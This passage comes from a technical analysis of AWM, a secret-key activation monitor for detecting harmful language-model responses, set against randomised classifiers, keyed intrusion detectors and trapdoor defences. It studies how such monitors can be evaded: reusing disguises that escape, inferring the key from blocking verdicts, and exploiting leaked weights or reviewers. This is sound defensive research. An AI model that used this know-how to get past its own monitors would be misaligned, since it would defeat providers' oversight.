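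The assumption that each response either escapes all keys or has the same probability q is also too simple. Suppose instead that m(x) varies evenly between 0 and 0.555 across responses. A response that has escaped one key would then escape another 37% of the time, as in the cross-key test, and 1.9% of responses would escape four keys. Of those, 46% would escape a fifth, which is about seven of 16, and the test found six. In this case Aremu and colleagues' explanation would be partly right, because some responses are harder to catch than others whatever the key, but no response would escape every key and V would be 0.555. Researchers would need more than 200 responses that survive four keys, and so about 14,000 candidates, to distinguish a fifth-key rate of 37% from 46% with reasonable confidence.

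A more informative test would run the same few hundred harmful responses against many keys and count how many detectors miss each one. Aremu and colleagues report four hours of fine-tuning per model, so 20 keys would take about 80 hours on one graphics card. A response with an m(x) of 0.555 would escape all 20 detectors about 8 times in a million, so any response that escaped them all would almost certainly have an m(x) close to 1. A new key would not help with such a response, so the provider would know to correct the labels or add similar training examples.

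### One draw for the deployment or one for each query

AWM's key stays fixed as long as the provider serves the same fine-tuned model. Other randomised classifiers make a new random choice for every input, either by adding noise or by picking one of several models. The two designs give an attacker the same chance of success on the first attempt but different chances on later attempts.

Suppose a response has a 37% chance of escaping detection, and the attacker obtains it five times. The five outcomes are independent if the detector draws a new key each time, but identical if the key is fixed.

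| | Fresh draw for each query | Fixed key |
|---|---|---|
| All five escape | 0.7% | 37% |
| At least one escapes | 90% | 37% |

The better design depends on what the provider wants to prevent. If the monitor works as a filter and the attacker needs only one unblocked answer, fresh randomness is dangerous because every attempt gives him another chance. If the monitor is meant to find people who misuse the model, fresh randomness helps, because someone who repeats a disguise five times has a 99.3% chance of raising at least one alert. With a fixed key, that chance stays at 63% however often he repeats the disguise.

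AWM is meant for detection, so its fixed key is at a disadvantage against an attacker who finds one working disguise and keeps using it. Aremu and colleagues' tests don't measure this, because each one ends at the first harmful response. An attacker who sends five different disguises falls somewhere between the two columns. If the detector's misses were independent across disguises, the attacker's chances would be the same as with fresh draws, but disguises of the same kind tend to escape detection together.

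Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that defences meant to withstand an attacker with full access should avoid randomness where possible. They found that randomness can make a deployed defence less secure than a deterministic version of it. It also complicates testing, since an attack may fail because the defence is strong or because of one lucky draw. They report that removing the randomness makes a defence easier to evaluate and does not weaken a robust one. Their objection applies mainly to randomness drawn anew for each query. An AWM detector is deterministic once the provider has chosen a key, so a tester who holds the key always gets the same score for the same activations. The tester would still need to repeat the test with other keys to learn how much the result depends on the choice of key.

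A defender can also combine the two kinds of randomness. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) randomised both the training and the use of detectors for network intrusions and spam. The method made random forests, which already combine many partly random decision trees, harder to evade. For AWM, the equivalent would be to serve several models with different keys and pick one at random for each request. Each extra key would require another fine-tuned copy in memory, about 15 gigabytes for a 7B model, and another set of quality checks.

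### Theorems for and against randomised classifiers

Mathematicians have studied whether randomness helps a classifier even when the attacker knows everything except the outcome of the random draw. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because they make different assumptions about the attacker and the defender's alternatives.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, model attack and defence as a zero-sum game. The defender chooses a two-class classifier, and the attacker alters each input by a small amount. They prove that the game has no equilibrium if neither side uses randomness. For any classifier the defender picks, there is an attack tailored to it, and some other classifier would have done better against that attack. It follows that an attack designed to work against any classifier is always weaker than one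 tailored to a known classifier. This supports the idea behind a secret key, although the theorem does not establish how much weaker the general attack is.

They also proved that, for any given deterministic classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers does better in the worst case. The mixture consists of the original classifier and a second one built to resist the best attack on the original. They illustrated this with eight points that an attacker can push across a classifier's boundary. Retraining the classifier in the usual way protects five of these points but exposes four new ones, leaving seven vulnerable. If the defender instead tosses a coin to choose between the two classifiers, two of the old attacks always succeed, while the other six and three new ones each succeed half the time. On average, 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 attacks succeed.

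Experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, seemed to confirm the benefit. Under attack, the mixture classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained on attacked images. On ordinary images, the mixture scored 80% and the single classifier 83%. Later work cast doubt on these figures. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, report that recent research had found existing methods of building such mixtures more vulnerable than their designers claimed. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues include the training method of Pinot and colleagues among those that proved inadequate.

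The main theoretical argument against randomness also comes from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues. They proved that for any random mixture of two-class classifiers, some deterministic classifier does at least as well under attack. The deterministic classifier runs every member of the mixture and raises an alert if enough of them do.

The three-key example with separate misses shows why this works. Suppose that each detector also raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless responses, and that no two detectors do so on the same response.

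| Rule | False-positive rate | Attacker's best chance |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one key at random | 1% | 1/3 |
| Alert if at least one detector flags | 3% | 0 |
| Alert if at least two detectors flag | 0% | 0 |
| Alert only if all three flag | 0% | 1 |

The random key's figures are exactly the averages of those for the three voting rules. For any weighted sum of the two error rates, at least one rule must therefore do at least as well as the random key, and here the two-vote rule beats it on both rates. The equality holds in general for two-class decisions, because the attacker's best choice against every voting rule is the response that the fewest detectors flag. The best rule also needs no secret key, since the attacker gains nothing by knowing which three detectors are voting.

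*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for classifiers that add random noise to their inputs. It gives a general method for turning such a classifier into a deterministic one that performs equally well.

These results are consistent with those of Pinot and colleagues, because their game penalises the attacker for altering inputs, whereas the voting theorem assumes that he can alter them freely. The theorem also allows the defender to use a more complex classifier than any member of the original family. If the defender must use a single member, the matching penny gap determines whether drawing one at random is better.

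Computation is the main obstacle to using the vote in an activation monitor. Each AWM detector works only with its own fine-tuned model, so a vote among three keys would triple the computation for every response, while a single secret key adds almost none. Ordinary probes can all use the same model's activations, so a vote among them takes little extra computation. But retraining a probe tends to produce much the same direction, so the probes probably share most of their misses, and a vote can't recover a response that all of them miss. The theorem also adds misses and false alarms together, so it doesn't guarantee a vote that keeps the false-positive rate below a fixed limit such as 1%.

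Some of the assumptions behind these theorems suit activation monitors well. The attacker knows how the defender draws the classifier but not which one was drawn (Kerckhoffs's principle). An alert is a two-class decision. The analysis covers the average result of one attempt, which fits the rules of Aremu and colleagues' game. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also proved that randomness is useless if the family of classifiers is rich enough, meaning that for every two members it also contains one that flags whatever either flags and one that flags only what both flag. Detectors with one direction and one threshold do not generally form such a family, so the theorem does not rule out a benefit from a key.

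The theorems also assume small changes to an input, such as faint noise on an image, but an attacker can reword a prompt completely as long as the response remains harmful. The formula for the gap still applies to this larger set of choices because it doesn't depend on the changes being small, but the attacker is more likely to find a shared miss. The proofs of Pinot and colleagues, by contrast, rely on the distance between each input and the boundary, and on a penalty for changing the input. A user who is caught may lose his account, but he faces no penalty for rewording a prompt.

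The two-class assumption fails when AWM uses a separate direction for each policy and reports which policy a response broke. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that with more than two classes, a random classifier in some cases does strictly better than every deterministic one. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) have begun to study these cases with graph theory in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*.

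### Guarantees that rest on computation

A classifier can be given the kind of guarantee that a cipher has. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) did this with digital signatures in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. The holder of a private key can compute a short signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Forging a signature without the private key is infeasible if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptographers believe they do.

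Garg and colleagues started with a classification task in which small changes to an input can fool the classifier. They attached to every input a signature and the public key needed to check it, encoding the key so that an attacker could not replace it without making large changes. Their classifier first checks the signature and rejects the input if it is invalid. An attacker who alters the input must forge a new signature, which is not possible in any realistic amount of time, so the error rate under attack is practically no higher than on ordinary inputs. An attacker with unlimited computing power could forge the signature by trying every possibility, and the classifier would be as vulnerable as before. Garg and colleagues also proved a converse: if limiting the attacker's computing power makes any classifier this much more robust, then computationally hard problems of the kind that cryptography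 needs must exist.

The construction works by changing the task so that inputs carry signatures, which ordinary images and texts do not have. Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks can benefit from computational hardness. It is hard to see how a monitor could use their method. A signature proves that nobody has altered a text since it was signed, but a harmful response is a new text with no approved original. If the provider's servers signed every response, the signature would show where the text came from but not whether it was harmful.

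Aremu and colleagues allow the attacker unlimited computing power, which would break most ciphers, so AWM's protection does not depend on computational hardness. An attacker who built a detector for each of the 10³⁸ keys would learn m(x) exactly for every response, but without any information about the deployed key he would still win with probability V. In this respect the guarantee is stronger than a cipher's. However, V depends on how the trained detectors behave, and a longer key does not lower it.

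Garg and colleagues point out that claims of robustness in their sense can be refuted efficiently, because anyone who can break the classifier can prove it by playing the game and winning more often than the claim allows. The same is true of claims about V. If a provider claimed that no harmful response escapes detection under more than half of all keys, a critic could refute this with one response that escapes 70 out of 100 detectors with newly drawn keys. Failing to find such a response would not prove the claim, because there are always more harmful responses to try. Tests can therefore establish a lower bound on V but not an upper bound.

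## How the key can leak, and what it takes to replace it

The results for AWM assume that the attacker never learns whether the deployed detector flagged a response. A provider could guarantee this only by never acting on an alert, which would make the monitor pointless. Aremu and colleagues want the monitor to support reviews and repairs, and each of these can eventually show an outsider that an alert occurred.

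### What enforcement reveals

Cutting off a response gives the attacker the clearest signal, because he learns the monitor's verdict on that response within seconds. A warning or a suspended account comes later and may follow hundreds of responses, so he cannot easily trace it to one of them. Repairs to the model can also give him information. If the model starts refusing requests that use a disguise soon after he has tried it, he can infer that the provider noticed.

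Information theory limits how much one verdict can reveal. If the attacker thinks that a response will raise an alert with probability p, learning the outcome gives him on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. A harmless response with a 1% chance of an alert yields 0.08 bits. A harmful response prepared with a surrogate has about a 63% chance of an alert and yields 0.95 bits, close to the maximum of one bit. The provider therefore gives away most when it reveals verdicts on the responses it most wants to stop. A message that also names the broken policy, out of 20 possible ones, can add another 4.3 bits.

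Identifying a key of 128 random bits would take at least about 128 such verdicts, but an attacker who only wants to evade the monitor needs far fewer. If the service normally blocks what it flags, a single unblocked response may be all the feedback the attacker needs.

*FORK* (2026), a guardrail for AI agents, assumes that attackers read every refusal. One precaution for a keyed monitor is to have it only log, while a separate filter without a key does all the visible blocking. Attackers may learn to get past the filter, but they learn nothing about the key from its decisions.

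A provider might hold back a response for review when its score is close to the threshold. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) analyses classifiers that can abstain in this way. Abstaining near the boundary is the best policy against an adversary who already knows the boundary and tries to push an input across it, but the worst against one who is still trying to learn where it lies, because every abstention shows him that the boundary is close.

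Gaikwad compared how many queries an adversary needs to reconstruct a classifier's boundary to within an error ε when the classifier abstains at a fixed rate and when it abstains near the boundary. Ignoring smaller factors, the number grows in proportion to d/ε in the first case and d log(1/ε) in the second, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the first number by about 100 and the second only by a small factor. These formulas do not give a query count for AWM, because the attacker chooses only the prompt and the model writes the response that the detector scores. They still suggest that a provider with a secret detector should select responses for visible checks at random, not by their distance from the threshold.

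### Silent logging, delayed action and immediate blocking

Suppose 100 attackers each have one disguise and request ten harmful responses a day for four weeks. With the key in use, 37 of the disguises always escape detection and the other 63 never do. The table compares three policies, assuming that nobody changes disguise or opens a new account.

| Provider's action | Harmful responses delivered | Attackers identified | What a flagged attacker learns |
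|---|---|---|---|
| Silent logging | 28,000 | 63 | nothing |
| Suspensions at the end of each week | 14,770 | 63 | one verdict on 70 responses |
| Immediate blocking | 10,360 | 63 | a verdict on every response |

The ranking that puts immediate blocking first assumes that nobody adapts. Suppose instead that flagged attackers return with new accounts and new disguises, and that each disguise has an independent 37% chance of working. On average, an attacker will fail 1.7 times before he succeeds. With immediate blocking, he can get through these failures in minutes. The service then delivers all but about 170 of the 28,000 harmful responses, and an attacker raises no more alerts once he has a working disguise. With weekly suspensions, the same search takes about 12 days, though he can shorten it by running several accounts at once. With silent logging, he never learns that he needs a new disguise,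 and the provider collects a complete record of what 63 of the 100 attackers did.

The choice between blocking and logging therefore depends on how much harm one response can do. Someone who generates spam or fraudulent messages needs thousands of responses, so a provider can watch for a week and then close the account. A single response that gives usable help towards a weapon may be too dangerous to deliver, even if blocking it reveals the monitor's verdict. A provider that uses a separate direction for each policy could block on some policies and only log on others. Because the directions are nearly orthogonal, visible verdicts on one should reveal little about the rest, although nobody has tested this.

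The provider can also make delayed action less informative by varying the delay, closing accounts in batches and not naming the response that led to the decision. But each measure gives real attackers more time or makes it harder for honest users to understand what happened to them.

### Two keyed intrusion detectors

Security researchers tried secret keys in detectors long before language models. Their detectors learned what normal network traffic looked like and flagged data that differed from it as a possible attack. Attackers responded with mimicry, padding an attack with normal-looking material to lower its score.

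Anagram, a detector from 2006, learned the short byte sequences that occur in a site's normal traffic. It scored each packet (a small unit of network data) by the share of its sequences that were new. To make mimicry harder, Anagram used a secret random mask to divide the bytes of every packet into two parts, scored the parts separately and used the higher score. For example, if 20 of a packet's 100 sequences are new, the whole packet scores 20%. If the mask puts 18 of the new sequences in one half and two in the other, the score rises to 36%. An attacker who did not know the mask could not tell which bytes would be scored together, so they had to make every possible part look normal.

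The designers kept each masked stretch at least ten bytes long, because a finer mask would have broken up the sequences the detector learned. On average, the masked versions produced about as many false alarms as the unmasked version, but the rate varied more from mask to mask.

KIDS (Keyed Intrusion Detection System), presented in 2010, built the key into its model of normal traffic. Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) had already described the idea in *Kerckhoffs' Principle for Intrusion Detection*. The secret key was the set of characters, called delimiters, at which their detector split traffic into "words". The detector scored each packet by the percentage of its words that it had not seen in training. If the delimiters are the space, the slash and the full stop, the text "GET /index.html" contains the words "GET", "index" and "html". If they are the letters d and t, the words are "GET /in",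 "ex.h" and "ml". An attacker who pads a packet with words that are normal under one key therefore adds many unfamiliar words under another.

The key had almost no effect on ordinary detection. With 20 delimiters chosen to suit web traffic, the detector learned about 33,000 words. Most normal packets scored below 10, and every packet in 15 test attacks scored at least 55. With 20 random delimiters, the detector learned about 42,000 words and the lowest attack score was again 55. With 15 random delimiters, the lowest was 56. Mrdovic and Perunicic drew the random delimiters from 119 character codes, which gives more than 10²² possible sets of 20.

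Both designs failed once the attacker could get feedback. Pastrana, Orfila and colleagues (2014) showed in *Randomized Anagram revisited* that an attacker who could interact with Anagram for a short time could recover its mask. Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015) reached the same conclusion about the key of KIDS. The number of possible keys did not protect either detector, because the detectors' reactions gave the attacker information about the key.

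These results do not prove that attackers can recover AWM's key, since the detectors work quite differently. But Mrdovic and Perunicic supported their idea with the same kind of evidence that supports AWM, an example in which an attacker prepared without the key and failed. Such a test cannot show how well the detector resists attackers who can see its verdicts.

Pastrana and colleagues also found that an attacker who knew the mask could evade Anagram more easily than if it had used no randomisation. They proposed a simple countermeasure to prevent key recovery. AWM with a leaked key might likewise be worse than an ordinary probe, but the cross-key test cannot settle this, because its evasion rate of 1.00 for matching keys holds by construction. A fair comparison would require the share of all candidate prompts that evaded AWM and the share that evaded an unkeyed probe.

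### Weights, insiders and shared keys

An attacker can also obtain the secret without any feedback from the detector. The fine-tuned weights are nearly as sensitive as the key, because fine-tuning trained the model to turn harmful activations towards the key direction. An attacker with the weights can study that effect directly, without guessing the seed, much as he could study harmful activations in a public model to copy an ordinary probe.

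A provider that uses AWM therefore cannot publish its fine-tuned model or install it on customers' own computers without giving up most of the protection. The weights are also harder to guard than the key, because a 7B model's weights take up about 15 gigabytes and must be on every server that runs it, while a 128-bit seed takes up 16 bytes and can be locked in special hardware. An interface that returns activations, or detailed probabilities for each word, would also show outsiders more of the fine-tuned model than its text does. Aremu and colleagues give their attacker unlimited queries to this model, but they report no attempt to infer the key from its answers.

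Few employees need to see the key, because software can draw the seed, generate the key direction and start the fine-tuning without displaying either. More people have access to the weights, and the staff who review alerts see verdicts every day. A reviewer who leaks verdicts to an attacker provides the feedback that the threat model rules out, even though the key stays secret. Leaking numerical scores would be worse, because they also show how close a response came to the threshold. The provider can limit this risk by showing reviewers the text of a response without its score, and by mixing in some responses that raised no alert.

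If a company uses one key for several services, a leak from the least secure service exposes all the others. Mrdovic and Perunicic proposed a different key for each site or server. Each new key required little retraining, because their detector only had to learn a new list of words. With AWM, each key needs its own fine-tuned model. But a company that serves several models has to fine-tune each of them anyway, so giving each one its own key adds no training.

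The company could derive each service's key from the service's name and one master secret, using a keyed hash, whose output looks random to anyone without the secret. It would then have only one secret to store, but anyone who stole it could rebuild every key. Independent random keys avoid this risk and require storing only a few more seeds.

### What a new key costs

Mrdovic and Perunicic saw being able to replace a key as one of its main advantages. If the key leaks, the defender can change it without redesigning the system. AWM's key can also be replaced, but this requires changing the model.

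To replace the key, the provider draws a new seed and fine-tunes again. It should start from the original base model, since a model already trained on the old key might keep part of the old mark, but it can reuse the labelled data. For the 7B model, fine-tuning takes four hours, and preparing adaptive attacks to test the new key thoroughly takes about 14. Both steps take more computing for larger models.

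The provider then has to calibrate the alert threshold for the new key. If it sets the threshold to flag 1% of a sample of 1,000 harmless responses, the true false-positive rate could by chance be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. On a service with a million responses, that means between 5,000 and 17,000 false alerts. With 10,000 harmless responses, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. Each new key brings a new error of this kind, so reviewers' workload may jump at each change unless the calibration set is large.

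The provider must also check the new model's quality. In the July version of their paper, Aremu and colleagues report the average and standard deviation of percentage scores on seven benchmarks over ten random seeds.

| Benchmark | Original | Average after AWM | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 53.7 | 53.8 | 0.6 |
| IFEval | 76.5 | 75.1 | 1.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.0 | 42.7 | 0.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 64.8 | 64.2 | 0.3 |
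| GSM8K | 76.6 | 74.9 | 1.8 |
| MATH-Hard | 49.6 | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 82.3 | 80.1 | 1.2 |

Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, varied most across the seeds. If the ten seeds are representative of new keys and the scores follow a normal distribution, about one key in six would lower the GSM8K score by more than 3.5 points, and about one in six would not lower it at all. The seven-point loss in the March version is three standard deviations above the average loss, so an unlucky seed probably doesn't explain it.

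A provider could fine-tune five models with different keys and deploy the best. Choosing one of five removes at most 2.3 bits from a 128-bit key, which is harmless as long as the provider judges the models only by quality and detection. The provider can also keep one of the others in reserve, already calibrated and tested, but that model needs the same protection as the deployed one. If the deployed model's key leaks, the provider can then switch models as fast as it can load new weights onto its servers.

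### What rotation can and cannot fix

Replacing the key regularly, even without any sign of a leak, limits how long stolen or inferred information remains useful. In the cross-key test, an average of 37% of the attacks that evaded the monitor under one key also evaded it under another. A new key should therefore block most of an attacker's working attacks, but some may still succeed.

After changing the key, a provider that has kept old transcripts can also run them through the new model and score them again. Judging by the cross-key test, the new detector might catch around 63% of the rehearsed attacks that the old one missed. It would also raise false alarms on about 1% of the harmless transcripts. The provider would have to store its users' conversations for longer, which creates a privacy risk.

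Rotating the key doesn't hinder an attacker who has never had any information about it, because his surrogate works as well against the next key as against the current one. Rotation also doesn't help with responses that escape detection under every key. If the leak came from a dishonest employee or an intruder who still has access, the new key will leak in the same way.

Another limit is that changing the key, however often, protects only the features that depend on it. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports an experiment in which secret factual questions were hidden in sessions with three commercial language models. A keyed hash generated a new question for each session, and an outsider could not compute which sessions contained one. But an attacker using a simple rule still recognised between 38% and 60% of the questions, because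 they were short and factual. Similarly, new keys would not fix AWM's tendency to miss brief harmful passages in long responses.

Deciding how often to rotate the key is difficult. Designers of processor caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data, face a similar problem. Some caches use a secret key to shuffle where they store data, so that a program cannot infer what another program is doing. These caches become insecure if an attacker can make many accesses under the same key, so they must change keys periodically. According to DRAC, a hardware security project at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, designers have traditionally set the interval by rule of thumb, and this has led to successful attacks.

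For AWM, the number of verdicts outsiders could have seen is a better basis for deciding when to replace the key than elapsed time. A monitor that only logs its verdicts might keep its key for months, while one that blocks thousands of responses a day might need a new key much sooner. Nobody knows how many visible verdicts a key can withstand, because the detector hasn't been tested against attackers who can query it, so any replacement interval is a guess.

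Using several keys at once takes extra memory on a small service. A large service already runs many copies of the same model, so it could divide 20 copies among four keys without using more memory. It would need four rounds of fine-tuning, calibration and quality checks, and would lose some flexibility in distributing work, because continuing a conversation takes the least computation on a copy with the same weights, where the provider can reuse earlier results. But an attacker who sees a disguise succeed would learn only that it works against one of the four keys. To use it repeatedly without raising an alert, he needs it to work against all four.

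### Notice, appeals and audits

Measures that protect the key from attackers also keep information from honest users. In their ethical statement, Aremu and colleagues warn that hidden detection without clear disclosure risks becoming opaque surveillance. They regard AWM as one part of a system that must also provide transparency, due process and oversight, but they do not describe that system. They add that AWM's effects depend on how providers set thresholds, what they log and how they respond to alarms.

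Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a provider can disclose some information without weakening security. It can announce that it monitors activations, list the policies it enforces, publish its false-positive rate and explain how long it keeps records.

Telling a user that the monitor flagged a particular response reveals a verdict. But without this information, a user whose account the provider has closed cannot properly contest the decision. The conflict is smaller if the provider never penalises anyone based on a score. A human reviewer can instead read the response and decide whether it broke a policy, and the user can dispute that judgement without seeing the score. The score would be of little use to the user anyway, because the cosine between an activation and a random vector does not explain what was wrong with a text.

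The notice would still reveal that something had drawn the reviewer's attention. The provider could create some doubt by also reviewing randomly chosen responses, but harmful ones are so rare that random review would lead to few notices. If 100 out of a million responses are harmful, reviewing 10,000 at random will find about one. Delaying the notice until after the next key change would protect the key better. But it would also leave a wrongly suspended user without an explanation for weeks, so a delay is more defensible for warnings than for suspensions.

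An outside auditor who receives the key and the weights can test everything, but becomes one more person who could leak them. An auditor who instead submits a large set of test responses and receives only overall error rates learns much less about the key, but could miss abuses that the test set doesn't cover. For example, if a provider added a secret direction for a political topic, a test of fraud and malware detection would not find it.

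Rotation can get around part of this problem, because the provider can give auditors a retired key along with the old model, training data and settings. The retired detector comes from the same procedure as the current one, so its error rates should be similar. To prove that the key is genuine, the provider can publish a hash of it, a fingerprint that outsiders cannot feasibly reverse, on the day it enters service. An auditor can later check that the key matches the hash and repeat the fine-tuning from the base model. If the resulting model behaves very differently from the one that was in service, the provider may have trained the deployed model to detect something undisclosed.

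## Other keyed detectors, and monitors that need no secret

Guarding and replacing AWM's key takes enough work that a provider should know what other defences could resist rehearsed attacks. Some alternatives also rely on a secret, but one that isn't a direction in the activations. Others have no secret and are designed to be difficult to evade even for an attacker with a copy of the monitor.

Most of the keyed designs come from image classification, where an attacker slightly changes the pixels of a correctly labelled picture until the classifier mislabels it. The attacker usually finds these changes from the classifier's gradients, which can be computed only with the classifier or a good surrogate. Tests of these designs count wrong labels, so their figures are not comparable with AWM's evasion rates.

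### Keys in the input and the output

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) describes a classifier that is trained only on shuffled images and receives every image with its pixels shuffled in an order set by a secret key. The attacker may know the design and the training data, and may see the label for any image he submits. He must not see the shuffled image, because comparing it with the original would reveal the key.

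Shuffling a whole image destroys the local shapes that help a classifier recognise objects. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, report that a classifier using whole-image shuffling labelled only 65% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95% for an unprotected classifier. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, its accuracy was 10%. They therefore shuffled pixel values only within small blocks and left the blocks in place. With blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered to 92%. Each block contains 48 colour values, which can be ordered in more than 10⁶¹ ways.

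AprilPyone and Kiya also tested whether attacks transfer between keys, much as in the AWM test. The attacker trained a surrogate classifier with his own key, made adversarial images against it, and sent them to the protected classifier, which mislabelled 5.1% of them. Preparing images against 30 guessed keys at once did no better, succeeding 1.7% of the time.

Two other keyed transformations each alter half of the values in each block, and the key determines which half. One inverts those values and the other encrypts them. Both have about 32 trillion possible keys. An attacker who had the classifier's weights but not its key could estimate the key for the inverting version well enough to succeed 78% of the time. Against the encrypting version, the attacker succeeded 3.3% of the time. The number of keys is therefore a poor guide to how much the weights reveal about the key, and a provider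 worried about stolen AWM weights would have to test this directly.

These low success rates also depend on what the attacker can query. In the tests on block shuffling, he had to supply a guessed key with each query. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-Based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*, instead let him query the service as a user would, with the true key applied to his image. The success rate of one attack, run with the same settings in both papers, rose from 3.0% to 99.7%. The attacker succeeded without learning the key, because he could see from the service's answers which changes were working. The intrusion detectors Anagram and KIDS also failed once attackers could observe their responses.

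A key can also be applied to the classifier's output. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2018) gave each class a secret binary code and trained a network to output that code. The system rejects an image if the output matches none of the codes. For example, a seven-bit code for handwritten digits allows 128 possible outputs, of which only ten are valid. An attacker who wants a 3 to pass for an 8 has to make the network output the code for an 8 without knowing that code.

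The network with secret codes classified 98.6% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with 99.3% for the original. It rejected or correctly classified between 94% and 99% of the altered images, depending on the attack. The attacker knew the method but prepared the images on the original network, which has no codes. This attack was non-adaptive by the definition used for AWM, so the result does not show how well the codes would resist an attacker who practised on a network with codes of their own.

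### Several keyed models, or one key for each

AprilPyone and Kiya combined nine classifiers with different keys to resist attackers who can query the service. Users see the probabilities from one of them, the front-end model, but a majority vote of all nine decides the final label. An attacker who relies on the visible probabilities is therefore targeting mainly one of the nine votes. Three query attacks that succeeded at least 99% of the time against an unprotected classifier succeeded 8.9%, 1.7% and 0.8% of the time against the ensemble. The ensemble classified ordinary images as well as the unprotected model did.

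Different keys alone did not achieve this. When all nine classifiers shuffled blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, each with its own key, the most effective attack still succeeded 58% of the time. Its success rate fell to 8.9% when the front-end model used 16 × 16 blocks, so that it differed from the others in design as well as key. A provider that runs a visible filter alongside a silent keyed monitor would likewise do well to design the two differently. The ensemble's results also assume that the attacker's feedback comes from the front-end model. An attacker who could guide his search with the final labels would learn about the vote itself.

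Copying the ensemble with nine AWM keys would mean running nine fine-tuned language models for every response. Giving each deployed model a single key takes less compute. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) does this for image classifiers that run on phones or in cars, so that breaking one device's classifier would not break the rest. As with AWM, the defender fine-tunes a public model to work with a secret key.

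They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's parameters, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes those parameters and trains a small added set. LoRA trained about 1.6% as many parameters and took roughly a third of the computing time. The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that each version classified correctly with blocks of 16 × 16 pixels.

| Fine-tuning | Ordinary images | Attack prepared on the public model | Attack prepared on a surrogate with a guessed key |
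|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 82.0% | 78.7% | 79.6% |
| LoRA | 79.7% | 79.0% | 0.7% |

The two versions perform almost equally well on ordinary images and against attacks prepared on the public model. Only the attack using a surrogate with a guessed key shows that the LoRA version's key gives no protection. Smaller blocks helped, but even with 4 × 4 blocks the LoRA version's accuracy under this attack was only 52%. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that the added parameters did not fully capture the keyed shuffle, which would leave models with different keys too similar. A provider that used LoRA to produce AWM's keys with fewer resources could have the same problem. Its usual detection tests would not reveal this, so it would need to repeat the cross-key test with the LoRA-based keys.

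### Trapdoors

In the closest forerunner of AWM, *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) deliberately add a weakness to a classifier. They call it a trapdoor and compare it to a honeypot, a decoy computer that security teams set up to attract intruders. An attacker who wants a classifier to mistake a stop sign for another sign searches for a small change that causes the mistake. The defender makes one such change easy to find and watches for anyone who uses it.

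The defender first chooses a class to protect and a pattern Δ, such as a faint square of random pixels. He adds the pattern to some of the training images, labels those images as the protected class y*, and trains the classifier F to minimise

loss(y, F(x)) + λ · loss(y*, F(x + Δ))

where x is an ordinary image and y its correct label. The first term keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary images. The second teaches it to assign any image with the pattern to the protected class, and λ sets the balance between them. The defender then runs many images with the pattern through the trained classifier and averages their activations in one layer, usually the last before the output. This average is the trapdoor's signature S. In use, the system compares each image's activation g(x) with the signature:

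flag the image if cos(g(x), S) > φ

The threshold φ comes from the scores of harmless images, as in AWM.

Shan and colleagues tested trapdoors on digits, traffic signs, small photographs and faces, using six standard attacks. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a trapdoor for a single class caught at least 93.8% of the altered images. With a trapdoor for every class, including each of the 1,283 people in the face dataset, the detection rate was still at least 94%, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the lowest detection rate with every class protected was 88.3%. They also proved that an altered image whose activations resemble the trapdoor's signature will very probably fool the classifier. The proof explains why an attacker's search would tend to end at a trapdoor, but it does not show that every search will.

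Trapdoors and AWM use mostly the same method. In both, the defender trains a model so that an unwanted event leaves a signature in its activations, measures the signature by cosine similarity, and can use a separate signature for each class or policy. They differ in what they detect. A trapdoor responds to how an attacker searches for an input that fools the classifier, whereas AWM responds to what the model writes. Trapdoors therefore need no examples of attacks, but they miss any attack that fools the classifier without using the planted pattern. AWM needs thousands of labelled responses, but in principle it can detect a harmful response however the user obtained it.

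The secret also enters at a different stage. AWM's key fixes a direction in activation space, and training moves the activations towards it. With a trapdoor, the defender chooses an image pattern, and training determines the direction it produces. The signatures of two patterns need not be nearly orthogonal. Detection was slightly weaker with trapdoors for all classes than for one, especially in the face model, where Shan and colleagues believe some of the many trapdoors interfered with each other.

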